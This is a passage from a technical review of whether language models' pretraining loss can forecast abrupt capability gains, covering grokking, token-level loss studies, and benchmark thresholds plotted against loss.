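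In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster, with few in between. The high cluster appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, though most runs still failed at that point. The share that succeeded then grew gradually with size, so a typical run may not succeed until the network is well above the smallest size at which success is possible.

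In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a trained 500-million-parameter model from Qwen2.5, a family of openly released language models, because pretraining a large model 80 times would have cost too much. They made 80 copies, reset each copy's final attention layer and output layer to different random values, and trained each one further on news text mixed with some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored 25% or more. The split persisted when they measured the loss on the answers instead of the percentage correct. However, the distribution of training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak.

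A score near 0% is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The failing copies had not learned to answer in the required format, so the experiment mainly shows a split in format-following, not in knowledge. Still, you clearly can't tell from the overall loss which group a model belongs to, which matters to a developer who can afford only one large run.

### Progress that neither loss nor accuracy registers

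A sudden improvement in output can follow a long period of gradual change inside the network. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed this by training many kinds of network on parity, a task that requires finding the few bits that matter among many that do not. The error rate usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. If the networks had been searching at random, they would occasionally have succeeded early by luck, but none did in a million runs. Their weights moved steadily towards the solution throughout the plateau.

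An idealised network they analysed shows why the error rate misses this. The network multiplies three weighted sums, each over its own group of bits, and one bit in each group matters. All weights start at 1. On average, training leaves the weights on irrelevant bits alone and raises the weight *w* on each relevant bit at a rate equal to the product of the other two relevant weights. The three stay equal, so

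dw/dt = w²

and w = 1/(1 − t), if *t* runs from 0 to 1 over the whole of training. With 100 bits in each group, the relevant bit has little influence on its sum until its weight is near 10, because the other 99 contribute random noise of about that size. The approximate error rates are then:

| Share of training time elapsed | Weight on each relevant bit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
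| 50% | 2 | 49.8% |
| 75% | 4 | 48.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 34% |
| 96% | 25 | 2% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled but the error rate has barely changed. Barak and colleagues proved that as the groups get larger, the share of time the network spends at 49% error or worse approaches 100%.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found hidden progress in small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 113, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. They trained the networks on 30% of all possible pairs and tested them on the rest. The networks soon memorised the training pairs, but their accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

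Nanda and colleagues examined a finished network and worked out its method. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, using waves of five particular frequencies. They then went back to earlier checkpoints, kept only those five frequencies in the output and measured the loss. This restricted loss started falling between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while the ordinary training and test losses were both flat. The general method was forming throughout that period, but test performance jumped only when the network discarded what it had memorised.

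That measure was available only in hindsight, since it required the finished network's five frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that researchers usually derive progress measures this way. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come. Grokking is a special case, because it depends on a network memorising a limited set of examples. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, and both fell sharply after some delay.

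Language models can also improve internally before their outputs improve. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) separates what a model represents internally from what its final layer can turn into token probabilities. The two can develop at different times, with the largest lag early in training. A jump in the probability of the right token may therefore come from the final layer learning to use a distinction that the model already represented. The evidence concerns choices between two tokens, not complex abilities.

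These findings support Christiano's view that gradual internal change often precedes an abrupt gain in capability. They give no reason to rely more on the loss as a warning of such gains, because in the modular addition experiment the ordinary losses stayed flat while the model's method formed.

### Forecasts from the loss and from an internal precursor

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) compares the loss with an internal signal as predictors of when a skill emerges. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the seed, and recorded when each became good at predicting repeated text, which ranged from 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The internal signal was the strength of the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit. The other signal was the overall loss falling below a threshold, which Howe chose with hindsight to make the loss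 as predictive as possible.

Both signals ranked the 30 runs almost perfectly by when the skill would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the previous-token head gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point, while the loss gave 50 steps. The loss therefore showed the skill appearing but hardly forecast it. This was a favourable case for the loss, because the language was full of repetition and induction affected many tokens.

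The internal signal had weaknesses too. Howe designed a second language in which attention to the previous token was useful for reasons unrelated to induction, and trained ten models on it under conditions that prevented them from learning induction. The signal gave a false alarm in all ten. Requiring an early improvement in behaviour at the same time removed the false alarms. The 975-step interval also varied with the learning rate, more than doubling when the rate was halved. But the ratio of the step at which the skill arrived to the step at which the signal appeared stayed roughly constant, at about 1.19. Howe fixed a range around that ratio before training five new models at an untried learning rate, and all five fell within it.

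The method requires knowing which internal structure forms before the capability. Earlier research had identified that structure for induction, but Howe acknowledges that nobody has identified a precursor for most capabilities of concern. A company training its largest model also has neither 30 runs to calibrate on nor a set of runs in which the capability cannot form. A more general probe that did not need labelled data looked promising in Howe's grokking experiments but failed when he tested it on new runs.

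*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tested models from several families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that they reached fixed levels of accuracy on skills in much the same order, even when their training data differed. Similarities between the models' internal representations of tasks also predicted how performance on untested combinations of skills would develop. If the order is stable, a developer could use it to predict that one skill is likely to follow another, but not how quickly the second skill will improve.

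### The choice of skills and checkpoints

Widely spaced checkpoints can make skills look more sudden and more synchronised than they are. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints, Howe found that induction was nearly absent at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and fully developed at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), the next checkpoint. The skill appeared at "the same time" in all five only in the sense that it appeared somewhere between those two checkpoints.

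The models are also small by current standards. Baherwani and colleagues used models with at most a billion parameters, and most of the experiments on hidden progress used networks with one or two layers. Copying a number is also far simpler than finding a flaw in software, which draws on many skills that a model may learn at different times.

Selection bias is harder to correct for, because the skills in these experiments were not a random sample. Olsson and colleagues investigated a change that had left a bump in the loss, Barak and colleagues chose a task on which partial knowledge barely improves performance, and Baherwani and colleagues took some of their tasks from earlier reports of abrupt learning. Such experiments establish that some skills arrive suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly, but they cannot show what share of skills arrive this way. Measuring that share requires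 breaking down the loss without choosing a skill in advance.

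## Measurements of real language models token by token

To break down the loss without choosing a skill to measure, researchers can record it for each token of a held-out text and track how it changes as training continues or models grow. In these studies, the loss on single tokens changes far less smoothly than the average, but results differ on whether the loss on a typical token falls in one step, in several steps or gradually.

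### How the loss on single tokens changes

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tracked the perplexity of individual tokens during the training of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They fitted a trend line to each token's perplexity and sorted the tokens into those still improving, those that had levelled off and those getting worse. Only about 60% of tokens fell into one of these groups, and the rest fluctuated too much to classify. Many tokens that got worse in a 1.3-billion-parameter model also got worse at first in larger models, but then improved. When Xia and colleagues plotted the tokens against overall perplexity instead of training time, the curves for models of different sizes largely overlapped. This supports the premise that loss determines ability, at least for models that share their training text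 and design.

Michaud and colleagues used the same approach to test their theory of quanta on natural text. They recorded the losses of Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, the models' training data. The losses did not form two clusters, one high and one low, as they should if each token depended on a single skill that a model either has or lacks. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, while on most it improved at several sizes. There was only one run per size, so the sharp drops could have been noise.

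In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model five times with different random seeds and data orders. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and measured the loss on 1 million tokens that the models had not trained on. Many tokens had sudden rises and falls in loss, and these recurred from run to run. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Part of this similarity reflects how hard each token is to predict overall, but the total amount by which a token's loss rose during training also had a correlation of 0.79 between runs.

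Noise would not repeat this way. A particular batch of text cannot explain the changes either, because each run saw the data in a different order. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others.

Rising losses matter for the arithmetic limit on hidden gains, which is looser when some tokens get worse. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, measured how common such rises are. They took a trained model with about a billion parameters, trained it on a further 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, and tracked about 320,000 validation tokens:

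| Change in loss | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell from high to low | 26% |
| Rose from low to high | 12% |
| Stayed high | 11% |

If the loss on the 12% of tokens rose by an average of 0.5 nats, that would add 0.06 nats to the overall loss, enough to cancel a 6-nat drop on 1% of the tokens. The proportions may differ in ordinary pretraining, because this model had already learned general text and was adapting to a new subject.

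### Splitting a token's loss by direction

Even the loss on one token is a sum of several influences. Michaud and colleagues tried to separate skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameter changes in a small Pythia model would improve their prediction. Many groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. But the groups came from a fully trained model, so they did not show when it had learned each skill.

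Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, added the timing. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), treats a model's parameters as the coordinates of a point that moves during training. It splits each movement between checkpoints into parts along a set of perpendicular directions. The contribution of one direction to the change in a token's loss is then approximately

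slope of the token's loss along the direction × distance moved along it

plus a correction for curvature. A token whose loss falls by 0.05 nats between two checkpoints might have gained 0.20 nats from movement in one direction and lost 0.15 from movement in another. Its ordinary loss curve would show only the small net change.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions along which the overall loss curved most sharply at various points in training, and discarded any where movement had increased the average loss. For each remaining direction, they added up its contributions to each token's loss over time and grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes. A token can belong to different groups in different directions. They then located the sharpest bend in each curve. If a group's bends came, on average, after the total loss had levelled off, they called this a hidden breakthrough.

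They first tried the method on a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. In 457 + 268, the units add up to 15, so the model must write 5 and carry 1 into the tens. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well, because models learn the positions at different times, but it did not isolate carrying. POLCA found both:

| Curves used for clustering | Largest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
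|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss on each token | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change assigned to single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and analysed 12,600 tokens. Of 26 usable directions, 22 had at least one group that matched a simple grammatical pattern. One group was "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another was noun phrases that rename the phrase before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and its curve moved in the opposite direction to that of similar phrases in lists. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

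The addition results are good evidence that a smooth loss curve can conceal separate skills on the same tokens. They are weaker evidence that these skills emerge abruptly, because even a gentle curve has a sharpest bend, and the definition of a breakthrough sets no minimum sharpness. A hidden breakthrough in one direction also may not change what the model does. If the token's total loss falls smoothly, the probability the model gives the right token rises smoothly, even if the contribution from one direction changes suddenly. POLCA therefore provides better evidence about how a model improves gradually than about sudden changes in its behaviour.

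### The spectrum of learning times

The largest token-level study is by Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. They wanted to know whether the power law in the overall loss comes from the shape of each token's curve or from differences in when models learn each token. They made more than 110 training runs:

| Horizontal axis | Model size | Training tokens | Runs |
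|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion | 1 main run, 2 for comparison |
| Amount of data | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion | 50 |
| Model size | about 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion | 60 |

The 6-billion-parameter models and the 300-billion-token run were separate experiments. To compare models of different sizes, Wang and colleagues measured scale by the computation a model uses per token, which rose about twelvefold across the models.

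They fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the loss ℓ of each token:

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ·[1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here *a* is the position on the axis, ℓ_post is the loss after the drop, and Δ is the size of the drop. The midpoint of the drop, τ, is the token's learning time. λ is the sharpness, with larger values giving a narrower drop. The fit allows Δ to be negative for tokens whose loss rises.

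The rate at which a token's loss falls is then a single pulse centred on τ, with an area of Δ. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by learning time and aligned the centres of their pulses. The groups' average pulses had nearly the same shape, which let them replace every token's pulse with one shared pulse, *g*. They also counted how many tokens had each learning time, giving a distribution *p*(τ) that they call the learning-time spectrum. It roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and a long tail of progressively fewer learned later.

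If the pulse really is shared, the spectrum and the pulse together determine how fast the overall loss falls. Writing L′ for that rate,

L′(a) ≈ (p * g)(a) = ∫ p(τ)·g(a − τ) dτ

The asterisk stands for convolution, which places a copy of the pulse at every learning time and adds the copies. For example, if 1% of tokens have learning times within a given thousand steps, and the loss on each drops by 0.8 nats, the overall loss falls by about 0.008 nats over those steps. If *p*(τ) is proportional to τ^(−(1+α)) and the pulses are narrow compared with *a*, then L′ is proportional to a^(−(1+α)). Summing the remaining decreases in loss gives a reducible loss proportional to a^(−α), which is the usual scaling law.

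The reconstructed rate closely matched the measured one on all three axes. In further tests on 19-million-parameter models with different training texts and tokenisers, the reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate.

Wang and colleagues also altered the spectrum. They trained small models on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, counting only the loss on the final answer. With equal numbers of each length, the overall loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of a power law, while the loss on individual answers fell from chance level to almost zero within limited intervals. In an experiment on natural text, they gave more weight to documents containing many tokens that an earlier run had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. A model trained on the new mixture from step 2,000 reduced its validation loss 11% faster.

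This seems to be because the model learned tokens earlier, not because each drop became steeper. In the arithmetic experiments, giving more weight to examples the model was about to learn made it learn them earlier but left the pulses largely unchanged. So the loss curve is smooth partly because the training mixture spreads out the learning times. A developer who changes the mixture during training could bring many of those times closer together.

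### What the sigmoid fit assumes

Wang and colleagues describe token learning as stepwise in their title, but whether a drop is a step depends on its width. A sigmoid completes the middle 80% of its drop over a distance of 4.4/λ, so the median λ of 0.313 gives a width of 14 units. Wang and colleagues do not state the axis units for this figure. The typical drop would take 1.4% of training in a run 1,000 units long, but 14% in a run 100 units long, which few people would call a jump.

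The typical drop was also modest, with a median size of 0.815. If the losses are in nats, a drop of that size slightly more than doubles the probability of the right token, for instance from 20% to 45%. This is much smaller than the 5-nat gains used earlier to illustrate a model acquiring a skill it lacked. Code tokens had the largest and sharpest drops of the seven kinds of text, but only by about 5% in size and 14% in sharpness.

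The fit assigns each token exactly one learning time, however its loss fell. If a token's loss falls in two equal steps, one 20% and the other 80% of the way through a run, the closest sigmoid is a broad one centred at 50%, where the loss was not changing. A loss that falls in a straight line also gets a learning time in the middle of the run. Both cases would have an unusually low λ, so the full distribution of λ would show how many there are, but a median does not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they use the sigmoid to find the main drop in noisy data, not to describe the exact course of learning.

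The close reconstruction of L′ shows that the size and width of the drops vary little with learning time, so one average pulse can stand in for all of them. It does not show that the drops are narrow, because *p* and *g* both come from the same token curves whose total they reproduce, and a wide pulse can work as well as a narrow one.

In the solvable network of Nam and colleagues, skills that appear later also take proportionally longer to rise. A shared pulse on a linear axis instead means that late drops take about as many steps as early ones. If this also holds for rare skills, they would appear more abruptly, relative to the training that came before, than in that network. The shared pulse could partly be an artefact, because when a token's loss only fluctuates around a constant level, a sigmoid can fit one of the fluctuations and give it a learning time.

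*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation of the smooth curve that needs no spectrum of learning times. It attributes the curve to softmax, the function that converts a network's raw scores into probabilities. To be nearly certain of one token, a network needs large differences between its scores. In the paper's simplified model, the reducible loss is proportional to 1/β, where β is the spread of the scores, and β grows at a rate proportional to 1/β². So β grows as the cube root of training time, *t*, and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). The exponent does not depend on how common different skills are. The exponents fitted to losses from the later training of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models, were close to 1/3.

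Wang and colleagues argued that training dynamics do not cause the power law, because the loss on a given token dropped at similar times in independent runs. That rules out random noise in training, but not a systematic effect like the one Liu and colleagues describe, which would also repeat across runs. The softmax explanation, however, does not account for the sudden, repeatable rises and falls that Chang and colleagues observed on single tokens. Both processes may contribute, but the overall curve is not enough to tell them apart. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes three mechanisms that produce power-law curves with indistinguishable shapes.

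### One step or several

The one-step picture seems to contradict Michaud and colleagues' finding that most tokens improve at several model sizes. It also conflicts with the work of Chang and colleagues, who found that the curves for single tokens had too many peaks and dips for sigmoids and used flexible curves with 25 segments instead. Differences in measurement could explain much of this disagreement.

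One difference is that Chang and colleagues plotted loss against the logarithm of training steps, with checkpoints spaced closely at the start. Their models at first predicted words mostly by overall frequency, and did so most strongly at around step 1,000. The predictions then came to resemble those of a model that looks only at the previous word, then the previous two, and so on up to four. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found similar phases in models of three architectures with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Predictions of a given token can improve or worsen at each phase. On a linear axis, these early changes are squeezed against the left edge, since step 1,000 is only 0.1% of the way through a run of a million steps, and a sigmoid will tend to fit whatever happens later.

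The two studies also cover different ranges of scale. The Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues compared span a factor of about 340 in parameters, while the models on Wang and colleagues' size axis span a factor of about 12 in computation per token. A token that improves at three points across the wider range may well improve at only one in the narrower one.

Studies differ on what counts as learning a token. In the theoretical part of their work, Wang and colleagues assume that a token can depend on several regularities in language and that its learning time is when the model learns the last of them. Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill lowers the loss when it arrives. A single sigmoid fitted to the two-stage drop that Minniti and colleagues saw on a composite parity task would give only one learning time and miss one of the two stages.

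Both sets of measurements can be right if many tokens have one large drop in loss and several smaller ones. The remaining dispute is whether the smaller changes are steps. Researchers could test this by fitting one-step, many-step and gradual curves to the same tokens in some training runs and seeing which best predicts those tokens' losses in other runs. Wang and colleagues have published 1 million token curves that could help, but the test also needs repeated runs.

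### Tokens, skills and dangerous capabilities

A model's loss on a token can fall without the model learning a skill. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same loss first by relying on a word's frequency and later by more sophisticated reasoning. They also examined 122 tokens that seemed to be among the first the models learned, even though they were very improbable given the preceding four tokens. On 96% of these tokens, the models never did more than 5% better than chance. Michaelov and colleagues found that three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in models' predictions of words: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the context. Token losses therefore mostly measure knowledge of ordinary word patterns, and an ability such as finding software vulnerabilities could fall entirely within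 the remaining variation.

A skill affects many tokens, which a model may learn at different times. If a thousand tokens depend partly on the same skill and each improves suddenly, but the improvements are spread over half the run, their average loss falls gradually. Averaging over the tokens in a single document can already have this smoothing effect. In another experiment to speed up training, Wang and colleagues fitted a power law, rather than a sigmoid, to the loss on each document and extrapolated it to decide which documents to use next. This method relied on document losses being fairly predictable, and the resulting model reached given losses about 1.12 times as fast.

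Many tokens can instead improve together when the model acquires a shared component. Token curves can show which pattern a given skill follows only when researchers know which tokens depend on that skill.

Random samples of text also contain very few tokens that depend on rare skills. For a skill that helps to predict one token in a million, the expected numbers are:

| Study | Tokens followed | Expected number that use the skill |
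|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | about 10 million | 10 |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 million | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, published curves | 1 million | 1 |
| Lin and colleagues | about 320,000 | 0.3 |
| Michaelov and colleagues | about 110,000 | 0.1 |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues, English text | 12,600 | 0.01 |

These studies avoid the selection bias of experiments that start from a chosen skill, but they show only a general pattern and provide almost no direct evidence about the rare, specialised skills that matter most for weapons or cyberattacks. Wang and colleagues found that models learned code, rare tokens and tokens that require a long context later than other text. Chang and colleagues found that a token's frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in when models learned it.

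A dangerous capability is even further removed from pretraining loss, because it combines many skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracked 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Models mostly learned the combined tasks after their parts, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last tasks they learned. But a model can fail at a combined task even after it has learned every part.

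Token losses measure how well a model predicts each token of existing text when all the earlier tokens are correct. A model carrying out an attack has to continue from its own mistakes. A model could therefore predict each line of a written account of an attack fairly well and still be unable to carry one out.

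## Benchmark scores plotted against loss

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Scores measure ability more directly than token losses do, because the model has to choose or write an answer instead of assigning probabilities to text that someone else wrote. They also provide direct evidence about two premises of the argument from loss, that loss determines ability and that ability never changes steeply as loss falls.

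### Sudden scores and smooth log-likelihoods

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of scale and then rose. Four of its main examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. One of the four covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models' scores on it stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Scores for LaMDA, a family of models from Google, followed the same pattern but rose at about 10²³ operations. The scale at which an ability appears therefore depends on the model family as well as the task.

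A benchmark score that stays flat as models grow can still rise with further scale. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single worked example, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, an ordinary next-token model trained with about five times as much computation as Chinchilla, later scored above chance.

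The same paper measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks with sudden gains. That loss fell even among small models whose scores were flat. Perez based his proposal for a warning signal on this pattern. The paper concluded that the usual scores can hide real improvement, but that the smooth loss doesn't explain why the scores rise when they do or predict the scale at which they will.

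### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In their 2023 "mirage" paper, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed many of these jumps to researchers' choice of scoring rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that accuracy and exact-match scores jump while the underlying token probabilities follow a smooth power law.

An exact-match test gives credit only if every token is right, so a 10-token answer works like the earlier example of a task with ten steps in a row. If each token is right with probability *p*, given the ones before it, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰. Since the loss on each answer token, ℓ, is −ln *p*, the expected score is e^(−10ℓ). Now let the loss on these tokens follow a plain power law, halving with every tenfold increase in scale:

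| Relative scale | Loss per answer token | Probability of each token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 nats | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.50 nats | 61% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.25 nats | 78% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 nats | 88% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.0625 nats | 94% | 54% |

The values in the last column don't jump at any scale, but on a chart they seem to stay at zero and then rise sharply. A small test exaggerates this effect. With 100 questions, a model whose true success rate is 0.7% has about an even chance of getting none right.

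This calculation also gives a value for *K*, the most that ability can rise per nat, when loss is measured on the answer itself. The slope of e^(−nℓ) is never steeper than *n*, the length of the answer in tokens. The success rate on a 10-token answer can therefore rise by at most 10 percentage points for each hundredth of a nat that the loss falls, and the rate on a 100-token answer can rise by up to ten times as much. Success on long answers also comes later, because it requires a lower loss. To reach a 50% success rate, a model needs a loss of 0.069 nats per token on a 10-token answer and 0.0069 on a 100-token one.

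*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had made the same point about exact match but called it an incomplete explanation at best, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only has to pick an option. For these tasks, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the correct value, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, and small changes in probability cause only small changes in the score.

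Du and colleagues object that the Brier score can improve without any progress on the task. On a four-option test whose right answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that always gives A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model that gradually shifts from the first set of probabilities to the second improves smoothly in score but remains unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Only a score below 0.75 on such a test shows that a model can tell them apart. Du and colleagues estimated the equivalent chance levels for four BIG-bench tasks on which the 2023 paper had reported smooth Brier scores. They had to guess how that paper had scaled its figures, but if they guessed correctly, only the largest model did better than chance.

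A similar objection applies to the probability of the right answer. Suppose a small model has not learned that a multiple-choice question calls for a letter, and gives the right letter a probability of 0.1%. A larger model has learned that the answer will be A, B, C or D, and gives each 25%. The loss on the right answer has fallen by 5.5 nats, while accuracy is still at chance. Learning the format is progress, since the model could not succeed without it, but the drop in loss does not show how close the larger model is to answering correctly.

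So the scoring rule explains some jumps, especially on long answers that must be entirely correct to get credit. But a smoother score is not necessarily a more accurate measure of the same ability.

### A curve with a bend in it

Du and colleagues tried changing the other axis. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or computation, using two sets of models trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text:

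- three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested about every 43 billion tokens;
- 28 smaller models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

The 12 test sets came in six pairs, one English and one Chinese, and ranged from factual questions to mathematics.

On each test, the points from models of different sizes fell along one curve. The fit was closest on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, and HellaSwag, which asks how a described event is likely to continue. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on both. Loss predicted scores better than training computation did. When Du and colleagues plotted the same scores against computation, the points did not fall along one curve on most tests.

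On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, all three large models scored at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then improved gradually. These four were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge; C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese; GSM8K, a set of math word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

To test whether the scoring rule caused the bend, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score. The bend remained under both. The Brier score fell before the loss reached 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75, the score for uniform guessing. RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, so the question format does not explain the bend either. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is harder because RACE supplies the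 passage that contains the answer.

Du and colleagues did not repeat the rescoring on GSM8K, where a model writes out its working and has to arrive at the right number. Exact match is most likely to exaggerate a jump on this kind of task. The threshold also rests on only three training runs, because the 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four tests. Du and colleagues could not check it on other developers' models, because even the largest Pythia model did no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and the developers of LLaMA, which they also examined, had not released intermediate checkpoints. They did find similar bends on three BIG-bench tasks.

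They summarise the pattern in a formula. If chance counts as zero, the score is

- 0 when the loss *L* is above a threshold η (eta);
- *f*(L) when *L* is below η, where *f* rises as the loss falls.

Scores climbed gradually from the threshold in this experiment, so a small fall in loss still brought only a small gain in ability. This result supports the premise that loss determines ability, at least for models trained in the same way, and does not refute the premise that ability never rises steeply as loss falls.

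Thresholds like this make forecasting difficult, as in the invented case of Welsh translation. At a loss of 2.3, MMLU scores could not have shown whether they would begin to rise at 2.2, at 1.9 or never. Developers who use different training text or a different tokeniser also cannot assume that the 2.2 figure applies to their models. Du and colleagues add that further thresholds at lower losses are not guaranteed.

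Even a known threshold is hard to convert into a model size. With the amount of data fixed, Du and colleagues' formula puts the required number of parameters in proportion to

(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

where L∞ is the loss that an unlimitedly large model would reach on that data. Take the exponent α to be 0.34, as in the Chinchilla fits. If the threshold is 0.05 nats above L∞ instead of 0.10, the model has to be nearly eight times larger. The two estimates of the Chinchilla floor differ by 0.13 nats, so errors of this size are easy to make.

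### Equal loss on the same data

Du and colleagues kept the training text, tokeniser and architecture fixed, but later research suggests that only the text needs to be. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even when they differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokeniser. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity–capability correspondence. They checked it on two versions of the transformer that differ in where the network rescales its internal signals. On several tests, including one of easy science questions, accuracy depended on the loss, not the version. They had to choose tests on which very small models already do better than chance, so they could not look for thresholds.

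Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested whether the relationship between loss and benchmark scores holds when developers run short of new text. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some repeatedly on the same text and others on a mixture of original text and machine-written paraphrases. Both groups' benchmark scores fell on a single curve when plotted against loss on held-out text. This is a useful extension because the paraphrases changed what the models read.

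The study by Qin and colleagues is weaker evidence about individual abilities. One of their two measures was mean accuracy over five tests, which could hide differences on any one of them. The other covered GSM8K, TriviaQA, the programming test HumanEval and similar benchmarks. Models this small score close to chance on these, so Qin and colleagues measured the loss on the reference answers instead of the share of correct answers. Their curve for these tests shows that one loss predicts another, and it would not show a bend in accuracy like the one Du and colleagues found.

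Changing the training data can break the correspondence between loss and benchmark score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) give an example in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, using models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured every model's loss on C4, the two groups had the same HellaSwag score at the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4-trained models scored much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection seemed better. Saying that two models have equal loss is therefore incomplete without naming the text it was measured on, and the choice of text can change the result of the comparison.

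### Equal loss before further training

Other experiments found unequal abilities even among models trained on the same data. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used artificial text generated by known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. They trained models to fill in hidden words until the loss was close to that minimum. Then they tested how well the models could learn to classify text, either by training each model further or by training a simple classifier on its internal representations.

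Liu, Xie and colleagues found that models with practically the same pretraining loss differed in how well they did on later classification tasks. Classification kept improving with more pretraining after the loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Models trained with an extra objective, designed to make them bad at the later task without raising the loss, did worse than normally trained ones. The better models were in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less.

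These were small models on simplified text, and much closer to their floor than real language models get. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a related effect in more ordinary conditions. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, and developers commonly set its strength to 0.1. Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with various strengths, then trained each one further on sets of reasoning problems. In one group, the models had a billion parameters and saw 140 tokens of text per parameter:

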